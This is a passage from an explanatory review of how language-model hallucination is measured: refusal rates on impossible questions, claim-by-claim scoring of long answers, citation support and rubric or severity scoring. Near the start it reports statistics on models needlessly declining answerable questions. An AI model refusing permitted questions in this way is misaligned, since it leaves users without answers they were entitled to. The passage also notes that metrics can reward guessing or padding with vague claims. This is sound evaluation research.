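A model that refused every question would have a difference of zero between its refusal rates on impossible and answerable questions. Llama-3.1-8B comes close to that, although it was the second most resistant of the 13 models to prompts about nonexistent things. Claude 3 Haiku declined answerable questions slightly more often than impossible ones. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o were equally good at telling the two apart by this measure, but GPT-4o answered almost three times as many questions correctly, so the difference should be reported with accuracy.

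Across all 13 models, those that declined more answerable questions tended to accept fewer nonexistent things (a correlation of about −0.70). Much of the apparent resistance in these results is therefore probably a general readiness to decline. Jung and Gonen also found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on common real ones.

Needless refusals matter more when people rarely ask impossible questions. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 questions concern things that do not exist. At the rates in the table, Llama-3.1-405B would accept about one of the 10 and decline about 560 of the other 990. GPT-4o would accept about four and decline about 40. Most users would prefer GPT-4o, even though it is far less resistant. Everyday questions are easier than the ones in this test, so both models would decline fewer answerable questions in practice.

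Models don't retain everything in their training data, so a model is right to decline an answerable question if it would otherwise have guessed wrongly. A tester could estimate the number of needless refusals by making the model answer the questions it had declined and counting how many it got right.

False-premise tests have a similar problem, because a model can learn to challenge true premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that poor premise checking makes models worse at answering questions in general. A fair test should therefore include questions with true premises and count how often the model wrongly objects.

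### One trait or several

Similar tests give similar rankings. Bang and colleagues ranked 13 models on mixed names and on made-up businesses, events and products. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.59, which means they put about four in five pairs of models in the same order. In Jung and Gonen's results, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real ones, but at only 0.32 with abstention on common ones. A test with invented names may therefore indicate how a model handles obscure subjects, although Jung and Gonen's correlations come from only eight models, each counted several times.

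Tests of different kinds agree less. Anthropic also tests for "input hallucinations", in which a model claims to have tools it was not given or makes up the contents of a missing file. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one such test (89.5 to 84.8 percent) but lower on another (91.8 to 93.8 percent). These figures are the shares of prompts that the models handled correctly, although the article calls them hallucination rates. The 2-point gap on the second test could be due to chance.

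Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and gives stronger evidence that these are separate traits. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs. But it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to. If resistance were a single trait, these results should have moved in the same direction.

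None of these studies gave the same models all three kinds of test, but two models appear in both Jung and Gonen's results and Khurana and colleagues'. Llama 3.1 8B was the most resistant of six models to invented concepts, yet fabricated citations raised its hallucination rate on true claims more than any other model's. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 90 percent of prompts about invented medical terms, but fabricated citations raised its rate on true claims by less than 4 points. A tendency to doubt whatever the prompt contains could explain both results, because it helps a model reject things that do not exist but also leads it to reject true claims. Two models are too few to establish this, but their results justify reporting the tests separately instead of averaging them into one resistance score.

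## Counting errors claim by claim in long answers

The tests described so far give each reply a single score. That works for a name or a date, but a paragraph usually contains many statements, some right and some wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40 percent of them contained both supported and unsupported information.

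A grader who fails every answer containing an error mostly measures length, because longer answers have more chances to go wrong. Passing any answer that is mostly right would give an answer with one error the same grade as an answer with ten.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Researchers therefore split long answers into atomic claims, short statements that a grader can check one at a time. Take this invented reply to a request for a biography of Marie Curie:

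> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891 and studied at the Sorbonne. In 1903 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. She often hummed Polish songs in her laboratory. No scientist has been more inspiring.

A language model usually splits each sentence into claims and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, in the example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". It drops opinions, such as the example's last sentence. A program then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim, and a language model compares the claim with the results. The claim counts as supported if the evidence confirms it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unverifiable if the evidence does neither.

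| Sentence | Claims about Marie Curie | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in Warsaw; born in 1867 | Both supported |
| 2 | Moved to Paris in 1891; studied at the Sorbonne | Both supported |
| 3 | Shared the 1903 physics prize; shared it with Pierre Curie; was married to him | All supported |
| 4 | Won the chemistry prize; won it in 1921 | Prize supported, year contradicted (it was 1911) |
| 5 | Often hummed Polish songs in her laboratory | Unverifiable |
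| 6 | None, because the sentence is an opinion | Not counted |

If the search finds nothing about the humming, the reply has ten claims: eight supported, one contradicted and one unverifiable.

Language models split text into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer, but another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Some sentences are ambiguous even in context, and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduced Claimify, an extraction method that identifies such sentences instead of picking one reading.

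### FActScore and precision

FActScore established this way of checking long answers. It measures precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is its average precision over only the prompts it answered. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and the search engine Perplexity 71.5 percent. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system. Checking each biography cost $4, so the team built automatic versions, the best of which came within 2 points of the human scores.

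False statements only partly explain Perplexity's score, which is low for a system that could have copied Wikipedia. Annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant, and Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The published scores appear to include irrelevant claims in the denominator. Without them, Perplexity would score about 85 percent and ChatGPT about 65 percent.

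FActScore also counts opinions as claims. The opinion in the last sentence of the Curie reply would probably become an eleventh claim and be marked unsupported, which would lower precision from 8/10 (80 percent) to 8/11 (73 percent).

The formula assumes that every claim matters equally, that it is clear whether the source supports each one, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well, whereas an essay on the causes of a war would not.

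Precision also does not measure omissions. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a biography of Mary I of England is largely accurate but stops after her exclusion from the line of succession, without explaining how she became queen.

### SAFE, LongFact and F1@K

SAFE, a method from 2024, added a measure of completeness. It came with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. SAFE rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own, removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the prompt, and looks for evidence with Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

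Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted SAFE's formula for their own method, VeriScore. If an answer has n claims, S of them supported, and a complete answer should have at least K supported claims, then

- Precision: P = S / n
- Recall: R = S / K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim has support

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an answer scores well only if both are high. Suppose another model answers the request for a biography of Curie with one sentence: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and studied at the Sorbonne." All three of its claims are true.

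| | Short reply | Six-sentence reply |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 3 of 3 | 8 of 10 |
| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| Recall at K = 10 | 30% | 80% |
| F1@3 | 100% | 89% |
| F1@10 | 46% | 80% |
| F1@32 | 17% | 38% |

The short reply has higher precision but a lower F1@10. It would score higher on both if three supported claims were enough for a complete answer.

Bang and colleagues found the same reversal between two models from 2024. They wrote 250 prompts from Wikipedia pages, each requiring an answer of at least a paragraph, and checked the answers against Wikipedia. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama-3.1-405B, 65.2 percent to 56.9 percent. But the Llama model gave more supported claims and had a higher F1@32, 62.0 percent to 58.5 percent. GPT-4o beat both models on both measures.

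F1@K can also reward guessing, by the same rule as SimpleQA's F-score. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, a model scoring 60 percent raises its expected score by adding a claim that is only 35 percent likely to be supported. Once an answer has K supported claims, only precision can change, so a doubtful extra claim usually lowers the score.

Researchers set K in different ways. Bang and colleagues use 32 for every prompt. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers in a subject area, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Under either median rule, adding a few models that write long answers can raise K and lower the other models' scores, even though their answers haven't changed.

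*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. *VeriFact* (2025) avoids K by preparing a list of reference facts for each of 1,096 prompts and measuring how many of them an answer covers. This tests completeness better because adding minor facts can't make up for missing an essential one, though someone has to decide which facts belong on the list.

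### How finely to split

The same reply can get very different scores depending on how finely a program splits it into claims. The table shows three ways to split the Curie reply. The third adds five trivial claims, such as "Warsaw is a place" and "1903 is a year".

| Way of splitting | Supported claims | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 3 of 5 | 60% | 40% |
| One fact per claim | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
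| One fact per claim, plus trivial claims | 13 of 15 | 87% | 93% |

Splitting answers into finer claims changes F1@10 more than it changes precision, because it also produces more supported claims to count towards K. Setting K from answers split by the same program removes some of this effect, but a K taken from another study may be far too high or too low.

Real programs do produce trivial claims. Song and colleagues' annotators found that SAFE had extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text. From a sentence about Longwood House, it extracted four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. SAFE's relevance check is meant to remove unhelpful claims, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed verifiable ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeats this criticism.

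Splitting too finely can also remove context that a claim needs. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An older method, RefChecker, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as a separate claim, which a grader might mark wrong after finding a figure that includes the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the year and the exclusion in the claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong.

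TriQua keeps the main statement and its conditions together when searching for evidence but scores them separately, which allows partial credit. It counts repeated information only once. Liu and colleagues compared the three methods with human scores for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from 2023. With a large Qwen model doing the splitting and checking, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 8.2 points on average, RefChecker's by 8.5 and VeriScore's by 9.0. The improvement is small, and all three methods are too imprecise to tell apart two biographies whose scores differ by a few points. Because the human scores are based on atomic claims, the comparison may favour methods that split finely.

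*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. Its program maps the links between the people, things and dates in a sentence. If everything connects through short chains of links, a language model checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, the model checks each link separately. If it can't settle a link, it rewrites that link as a fuller claim and searches again. To test the method, Wang and colleagues matched human-checked claims to 5,020 sentences from 380 model answers. They report that the method had the best average score across five groups of models while keeping costs low.

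ElementCheck gives one verdict per sentence, and a single contradicted link makes the whole sentence contradicted. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks research reports written by AI agents, also judges each sentence as a whole. Scoring by sentence keeps the context but brings back some of the problem with judging whole answers, because long sentences have more chances to fail. Under this scoring, the Curie reply would get the 60 percent in the first row of the table.

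The best level of detail for splitting an answer into claims probably depends on the grader. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that splitting affected verification differently depending on which model did the checking. Researchers who change graders may therefore also need to change how they split claims.

### Serious errors among trivial claims

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can expose an error that a grader would otherwise miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence in which APOE4, a gene variant, increases two processes in nerve cells, "causing" one type of neuron to degenerate. The evidence supports both increases but not the conclusion. A program that checked the whole sentence accepted it, while one that checked the three claims separately rejected the third. The sentence still gets 67 percent precision despite its unsupported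 conclusion, because two of its three claims are supported.

According to *Core* (2024), a model can inflate its precision by adding vague or obviously true statements, or by rephrasing the facts it is most likely to have right. *Core* therefore counts only informative claims and removes duplicates. This keeps padding from raising the score, but a wrong birthplace still counts as much as a wrong diagnosis.

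*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) finds that precision methods are insensitive to errors in key information. It recommends giving important claims more weight but acknowledges that it isn't clear where the weights should come from. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them mention. This is easy to automate, but a crucial warning that most of the models leave out would get little weight.

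An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who later leaves him and goes out with John. If an answer mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event happened.

Zheng and colleagues had a language model reorder the events in this way in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They measured how well automatic graders could distinguish the accurate versions from the misleading ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore got 50.45. GPT-4o-mini did best of the graders they tested, with 64.23, when it read the text without splitting it. FActScore used the same model, so splitting probably removed the information about order. Zheng and colleagues'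 own method, which checks the order of events as well as the claims, beat the other claim-by-claim and sentence-by-sentence methods by more than 8 points. These tests used small or older models, and current ones may notice more reorderings.

### Errors that lead to other errors

One mistake can produce several wrong claims. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, education and career wrong, and precision counts each of these as a separate error. This is reasonable for estimating how much of the text a reader can trust, but it overstates how many mistakes the model made.

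Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate, and suggested that early errors might be part of the reason. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this with GPT-4o by changing a fact in the first sentence of each biography and having the model continue. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

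| Part of the biography | Precision, original opening | Precision, altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on the rest of the text. In ordinary biographies, a claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong, but the correlation was only about 0.1 and disappeared over longer distances. This is good evidence that errors don't usually accumulate in biographies, where later claims depend little on earlier details such as an exact birth date. It is weaker evidence about answers in which later statements do depend on earlier ones, such as a calculation or a legal argument.

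Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in precision to the model using up the facts it produces most reliably. When they asked for biographies of about 100 words, precision was 94.5 percent, compared with 92.2 percent at 200 words and 90.5 percent at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. Comparing two models' precision is therefore fairer if their answers are about the same length.

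### When a search finds no evidence

A claim without evidence may still be true. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 176 of the claims (55 percent) and contradicted only 9 (2.8 percent). The remaining 135 (42 percent) were inconclusive. Some were too vague to check, such as a claim about "a systematic review" that didn't say which one. For others, the search results left out part of the claim or didn't confirm how its parts were connected.

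Song and colleagues combined contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category because so few claims were contradicted. As a result, precision doesn't measure the share of claims that are false, which in their sample could be anywhere from about 3 percent to 45 percent.

The choice of source also affects which claims count as supported. FActScore checks a biography against one Wikipedia page. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director, although the film's page confirms it. Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, starts with one Wikipedia page and runs a web search only for claims that the page doesn't support. On 786 claims, BAFE agreed with human annotators 89 percent of the time, compared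 with 84 percent for SAFE and 70 percent for FActScore. BAFE took 7 minutes per answer, and SAFE took 28.

Automatic graders may also treat missing evidence as contradiction. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of the encyclopedic knowledge in language models, instructs its grader to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. Without that rule, missing evidence would inflate the number of claims counted as false. Recognising insufficient evidence is difficult even for systems designed to do so. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in one fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence.

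Leaving unverifiable claims out of the count would let a model invent details without losing points, because few sources will ever contradict an invented detail such as Curie's humming. Excluding the humming would raise the Curie reply's precision from 80 to 89 percent. But counting every unverifiable claim as an error penalises a model for true but obscure details. *Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids this choice by reporting supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims separately when it compares models.

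Claim-by-claim error counts still depend on the grader. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic graders to check the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One marked 28.8 percent as unsupported, and the other marked 11.0 percent.

### How developers and researchers report the results

Bang and colleagues report four figures for long answers: the share of prompts a model declined, precision, recall at K = 32 and F1@32. Their tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts against the model. Their precision figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much of an answer is true.

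*DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write reports, measures factuality as the share of extracted claims that are correct, regardless of how many claims a report contains. It assesses other qualities separately, but a short, cautious report can still rank first on factuality. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model, whereas Song and colleagues developed the method with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Two VeriScore results may therefore differ in both the grader and the value of K.

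The time needed to check claims also affects what researchers measure. *VeriFastScore* (2025) calculates that VeriScore extracts 23 claims from a typical 14-sentence answer and needs about 60 calls to language models and search engines, which takes roughly 100 seconds. The paper proposes a faster replacement, which makes it practical to test more prompts. Testing more prompts reduces random variation in a model's average score but doesn't correct mistakes the grader makes consistently.

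The share of prompts a model declines can affect a comparison, because a model may decline the prompts it would have answered worst. In Bang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B declined 23 percent of the prompts and GPT-4o declined 0.1 percent, so the Llama model's 45 percent precision was measured on only about three quarters of the prompts.

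## Answers and citations that are partly wrong

Testers can split a long answer into claims and give credit for the ones that are right. Short answers, references and tasks with many requirements can also be partly right, and testers score them in four main ways. They can fail anything that contains an error, add a separate "partial" verdict, average the scores of the parts, or weight each error by how serious it is.

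### Short answers that are nearly right

AA-Omniscience has a separate verdict, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but not at the right level of detail. In the coal coke example from Jackson and colleagues, the correct answer is "24.8", "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. Artificial Analysis kept this verdict in version 1.1.

A partial answer has the same effect as an abstention on all three of the benchmark's measures. It adds nothing to accuracy or the net score, and it increases the denominator of the hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, abstains on 20, and gives rounded or incomplete answers to the other 10. Its scores depend on how the grader marks those 10.

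| Verdict on the 10 answers | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially correct | 50% | 20/50 = 40% | 30 |
| Incorrect | 50% | 30/50 = 60% | 20 |
| Correct | 60% | 20/40 = 50% | 40 |

Marking the 10 answers as incorrect raises the hallucination rate by 20 points and leaves accuracy unchanged. Marking them as correct also raises the hallucination rate, because its denominator excludes correct answers, but it improves the other two measures. Readers can't tell from the three published measures how many answers were partial, because the formulas use only the sum of partial answers and abstentions.

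Treating a partial answer as an abstention undervalues it, because an engineer who needs a rough estimate can use "25" but not "I don't know". Awarding half a point would fix this but also reward vagueness. Suppose a model is certain that the value rounds to 25 and has probability q of getting the decimal right. Under the net score's rules, the precise answer scores q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. The rounded answer would score 0.5, so the model would do better to round unless q was above 75 percent. This incentive to round may be acceptable for a heating value, but not for a drug dose.

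### References with some details wrong

References are easier to split into parts than most answers. BibTeX is a file format that stores each detail of a reference in its own field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* scored nine fields in each of the 2,793 references that three models wrote. It marked each field as correct, partially correct, missing, substituted (copied from a different work), fabricated or not applicable.

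The table gives the share of correct fields across all three models combined. The last column is a judgement about ordinary searching, not a result of the study.

| Field | Correct | Can a reader find the work if only this field is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 91.1% | Yes |
| First author | 91.1% | Yes, by title |
| Year | 88.3% | Yes |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | Yes, by title |
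| Volume | 83.3% | Yes |
| Title | 80.6% | Usually, if the wording is close or the DOI works |
| Pages | 77.5% | Yes |
| DOI | 75.5% | Yes, by title |
| Issue number | 72.0% | Yes |

The prompt had already supplied the title and first author, so the results for those fields should be interpreted with care. Most of the wrong titles differed only slightly from the real ones. For its main author result, the study checked only the first author's surname. When it required every surname, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 79.6 percent, often because the model had left out co-authors.

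Most errors were omissions, with about 10 percent of all fields missing and 1.8 percent fabricated. A wrong DOI that leads to another real article is more harmful than a missing one, because it can mislead a reader who checks only that the link works.

A work is harder to find when its reference has several errors. A reader can work around a wrong title by searching for the author, journal and year, but has little to search with if the author is wrong too. Errors tended to occur together. When the author was wrong, the title was also wrong 71 percent of the time, and when the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98 percent of the time. The study recommends checking the author, venue and year to see whether a reference describes a different paper, though few references did. Of the 1,372 references with errors, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and 14 had three or more fields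 copied from other works.

The scoring rule makes a large difference to these results. By field, 83.6 percent of the details were correct, but only 50.9 percent of the references were correct in every field. (If the same errors had fallen at random, only about 23 percent of the references would have been free of them.) The rule also affects how the models compare:

| Model | Fields correct | References correct in every field |
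|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 53.0% |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude by field but 7 points lower by reference, because Claude's errors were concentrated in fewer references. The 7-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Gemini's lead over Claude shrank from 8.5 points by field to less than 1 point by reference.

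The choice of scoring rule can also affect how large an improvement looks. When the models revised their references against a bibliographic database, the share of correct fields rose by 8 points and the share of fully correct references rose by 27. The figure for fields is probably more useful to an author who will correct each reference by hand, because it reflects the amount of work left. Someone who plans to paste the references straight into a manuscript needs the figure for fully correct references.

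Some studies set a threshold between these two rules. According to the BibTeX study, Chelli and colleagues (2024) called a reference hallucinated if at least two of the title, first author and year were wrong. Under this definition, a reference with only a wrong page number isn't hallucinated, but a reference to a real paper with the wrong first author and year is, even if the title is enough to find the paper.

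### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can be perfect in every field and still be attached to a claim that the work doesn't bear out. Researchers usually measure such unsupported citations with citation precision and citation recall, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces to ALCE, a benchmark from 2023. In their simplest form:

- Citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / all claims that need a citation
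- Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a citation. Two claims have no citations, two have a total of three citations that don't support them, and six have a total of nine citations that do. Recall is 6/10, or 60 percent, and precision is 9/12, or 75 percent. Recall is lower because it also counts the claims with no citations. A report could raise its precision by citing sources only for its safest claims, but its recall would fall.

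Studies differ in how they treat partial support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, instructs its judging model to count a citation towards precision if the source supports some of the claim's key points. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, classify a sentence as a hallucination if its evidence supports only part of it. In GPTZero's check of the KPMG report, the support rate is 36 percent (12 of 33 citations) if partial support counts as failure and 58 percent (19 of 33) if it counts as success.

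The same two terms can also mean something else. *TaxoBench* (2026) defines recall as the share of the papers cited by experts that an AI agent also found. The best agent in the main test found 21 percent of them, but this score doesn't measure whether its citations were supported.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC tested citations in research reports that 14 models wrote with web search. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. The table shows five of the models.

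| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 scores almost as high as Claude Opus 4.5 on whether its citations are relevant, but 29 points lower on whether they support its claims.

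The support figures may be too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to earlier sentences without citations, which it may not have been meant to cover. The judging model also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute figures, though it may disadvantage a model that often puts one citation at the end of a long passage.

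Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls the models could make when searching. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload, because at every limit more than 92 percent of the links worked and more than 92 percent of the pages were relevant. They tested only two models, and the declines differed widely, so the size of the effect in other models is uncertain.

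Support is a weak point in other tests too. Rao and colleagues cite DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search engine Perplexity. The best deep research system scored 65 percent on it for citation quality. They also describe STORM, an earlier academic system with citation precision and recall of about 85 percent. Most of its errors were inaccurate paraphrases or connections that the sources didn't make, rather than invented sources.

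A low recall score doesn't show whether the claim or the citation is at fault. Hirsch and colleagues distinguished the two cases by comparing what each component of a research system received with what it wrote. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the main agent, which assembles the final report, introduced 84.7 percent of the errors that reached the report. About 31 percent of the main agent's errors were statements that its material didn't fully support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material itself had no citation. A reader can't verify such a statement from the report, but it may well be true.

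Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint in which three models with web search wrote 270 cardiology reviews containing 8,050 references. The share of references with a problem was 11.5 percent for GPT-5.5, 29.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6 percent of the problem references were fabricated, or fewer than 2 in every 1,000 references overall.

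Another 77 percent of the problem references were "misattributed", meaning that their identifier in PubMed, a database of medical literature, led to a different article. Such a reference may otherwise describe the right paper, so a wrong identifier isn't enough to justify Yesil Science's description of these references as real papers cited for claims they don't contain. The references are flawed by the definitions used here, but the results are weak evidence of how many claims lacked support.

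### Tasks with many requirements

For longer tasks, testers often write a list of criteria and check the answer against each one. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, did this for 100 questions about professional documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. If an answer meets g of the K criteria for its question, it gets two scores:

- Rubric score = g / K
- Strict pass = 1 if g = K, otherwise 0

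Artificial Analysis runs the same questions five times per model and calculates both averages, which it calls Mean Pass and All-pass, from the same 500 attempts. It uses All-pass as its headline figure. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar benchmark for spreadsheets, also records the share of criteria met and requires all of them for a pass.

Mean Pass and All-pass can be far apart. The 100 questions have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. If a model met each criterion 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, its Mean Pass would be 90 percent but its All-pass only about 26 percent (0.9 to the power of 12.75). In practice, failures tend to cluster in the hardest questions, which would make the gap smaller.

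Partial-credit and all-or-nothing scoring can rank models differently. Suppose model A meets nine of ten criteria on every task, while model B meets all ten on half the tasks and six on the other half. Model A scores higher with partial credit (90% to 80%), but model B scores higher if only answers that meet every criterion count (50% to 0%).

| | Mean Pass | All-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% |
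| Model B | 80% | 50% |

An expert reviewer has less to correct in Model A's output. Model B completes half the tasks without help, but this saves time only if the user can tell which tasks those are.

Garre and colleagues rank models by strict pass to learn what a model can get right every time. One of their questions is which five companies were first to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote in the document changes Mastercard's date, which removes it from the first five. An answer that includes Mastercard may name four of the right companies and still be wrong. Garre and colleagues reject scoring by similarity of wording because such an answer would score well. It could also score well on a rubric, depending on how many criteria the footnote affects.

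In the July 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest strict pass rate, 30.7 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 29.8 percent. The team kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it, so these rates don't show how often the models fail at ordinary document work. With only 100 questions, each rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

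Strict passing discards a lot of information when there are few tasks. Each professional field in GDP.pdf has about ten questions, so a model's All-pass for a field differs by about 10 points depending on whether it always passes or always fails a single question. Artificial Analysis reports results by field only as Mean Pass. Strict passing also depends on how the rubric divides a task into criteria. Adding even a minor criterion can lower a strict pass rate but never raise it.

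### Rating how serious an error is

Both scores weight all criteria equally. A severity scale gives more weight to errors that do more harm, which is closer to how people judge mistakes. The BibTeX study describes one such scale for citations, the Reference Hallucination Score, which divides seven fields into four major and three minor. Aljamaan and colleagues, who created the score, had librarians and physicians agree on the weights.

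Most severity scales have less evidence to support them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of how AI tools answer questions about documents, rates hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming. Mild ones add questionable details to correct information, and alarming ones are fundamentally distorted or completely made up. One author rated all the answers, so it is unknown whether another person would have rated them the same way.

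Scales with similar levels can also measure different things. *Tone Matters* (2026), which tests models that describe images, rates invented details on five levels by how confident and specific they are. An invented street name would score high on that scale even if nobody was likely to rely on it. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of errors by speech recognition programs, instead rates errors by how much they change the meaning.

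All the severity ratings in *HALAS* came from one model, GPT-4o mini, which judged each case five times. The paper reports high agreement among these ratings, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the model is consistent, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with its ratings.

Agreement between people and models can be much lower. *MHSafeEval* (2026) rates harm in simulated counselling sessions on a five-level scale. Its model and two human annotators agreed on whether a session was harmful (level 2 or above) in 78 to 87 percent of sessions, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Nearly all the sessions were harmful, so chance alone would have produced about 80 percent agreement for one annotator. Agreement on the exact level would probably be lower. The paper covers harmful advice rather than hallucination,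 but a severity scale for medical errors would require similar judgements.

People and models may also disagree about which errors matter. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared ratings for different kinds of errors in descriptions of pictures. In the condition with pictures, human ratings differed from the baseline by about 28 points for gender errors and about 20 for colour errors. GPT-4o's ratings differed by 9 and 2 points, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Weights based on GPT-4o's ratings would therefore be closer together for these two errors than weights based on human ratings.

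Annotators may agree more easily on what kind of error an answer contains than on how bad it is. Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators choose among six labels, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", for each of 50 sentences, and kappa was 0.71. The comparison is only suggestive, since the material and the annotators differed from those in the severity studies. Still, the result favours having graders record the type of error first and adding the weights later, where readers can see and change them.

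### One list under four rules

Suppose a model gives ten references, of which two are fabricated, three are flawed, one is unsupported and four are sound. A second model also gives ten, of which none are fabricated, one is flawed, six are unsupported and three are sound. The table shows each list's score out of 10.

| Rule | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for every real work | 8 | 10 |
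| 1 point for every sound reference, otherwise 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 point if sound, 0.5 if flawed or unsupported | 6 | 6.5 |
| 1 point if sound, 0.9 if flawed, 0.1 if unsupported | 6.8 | 4.5 |

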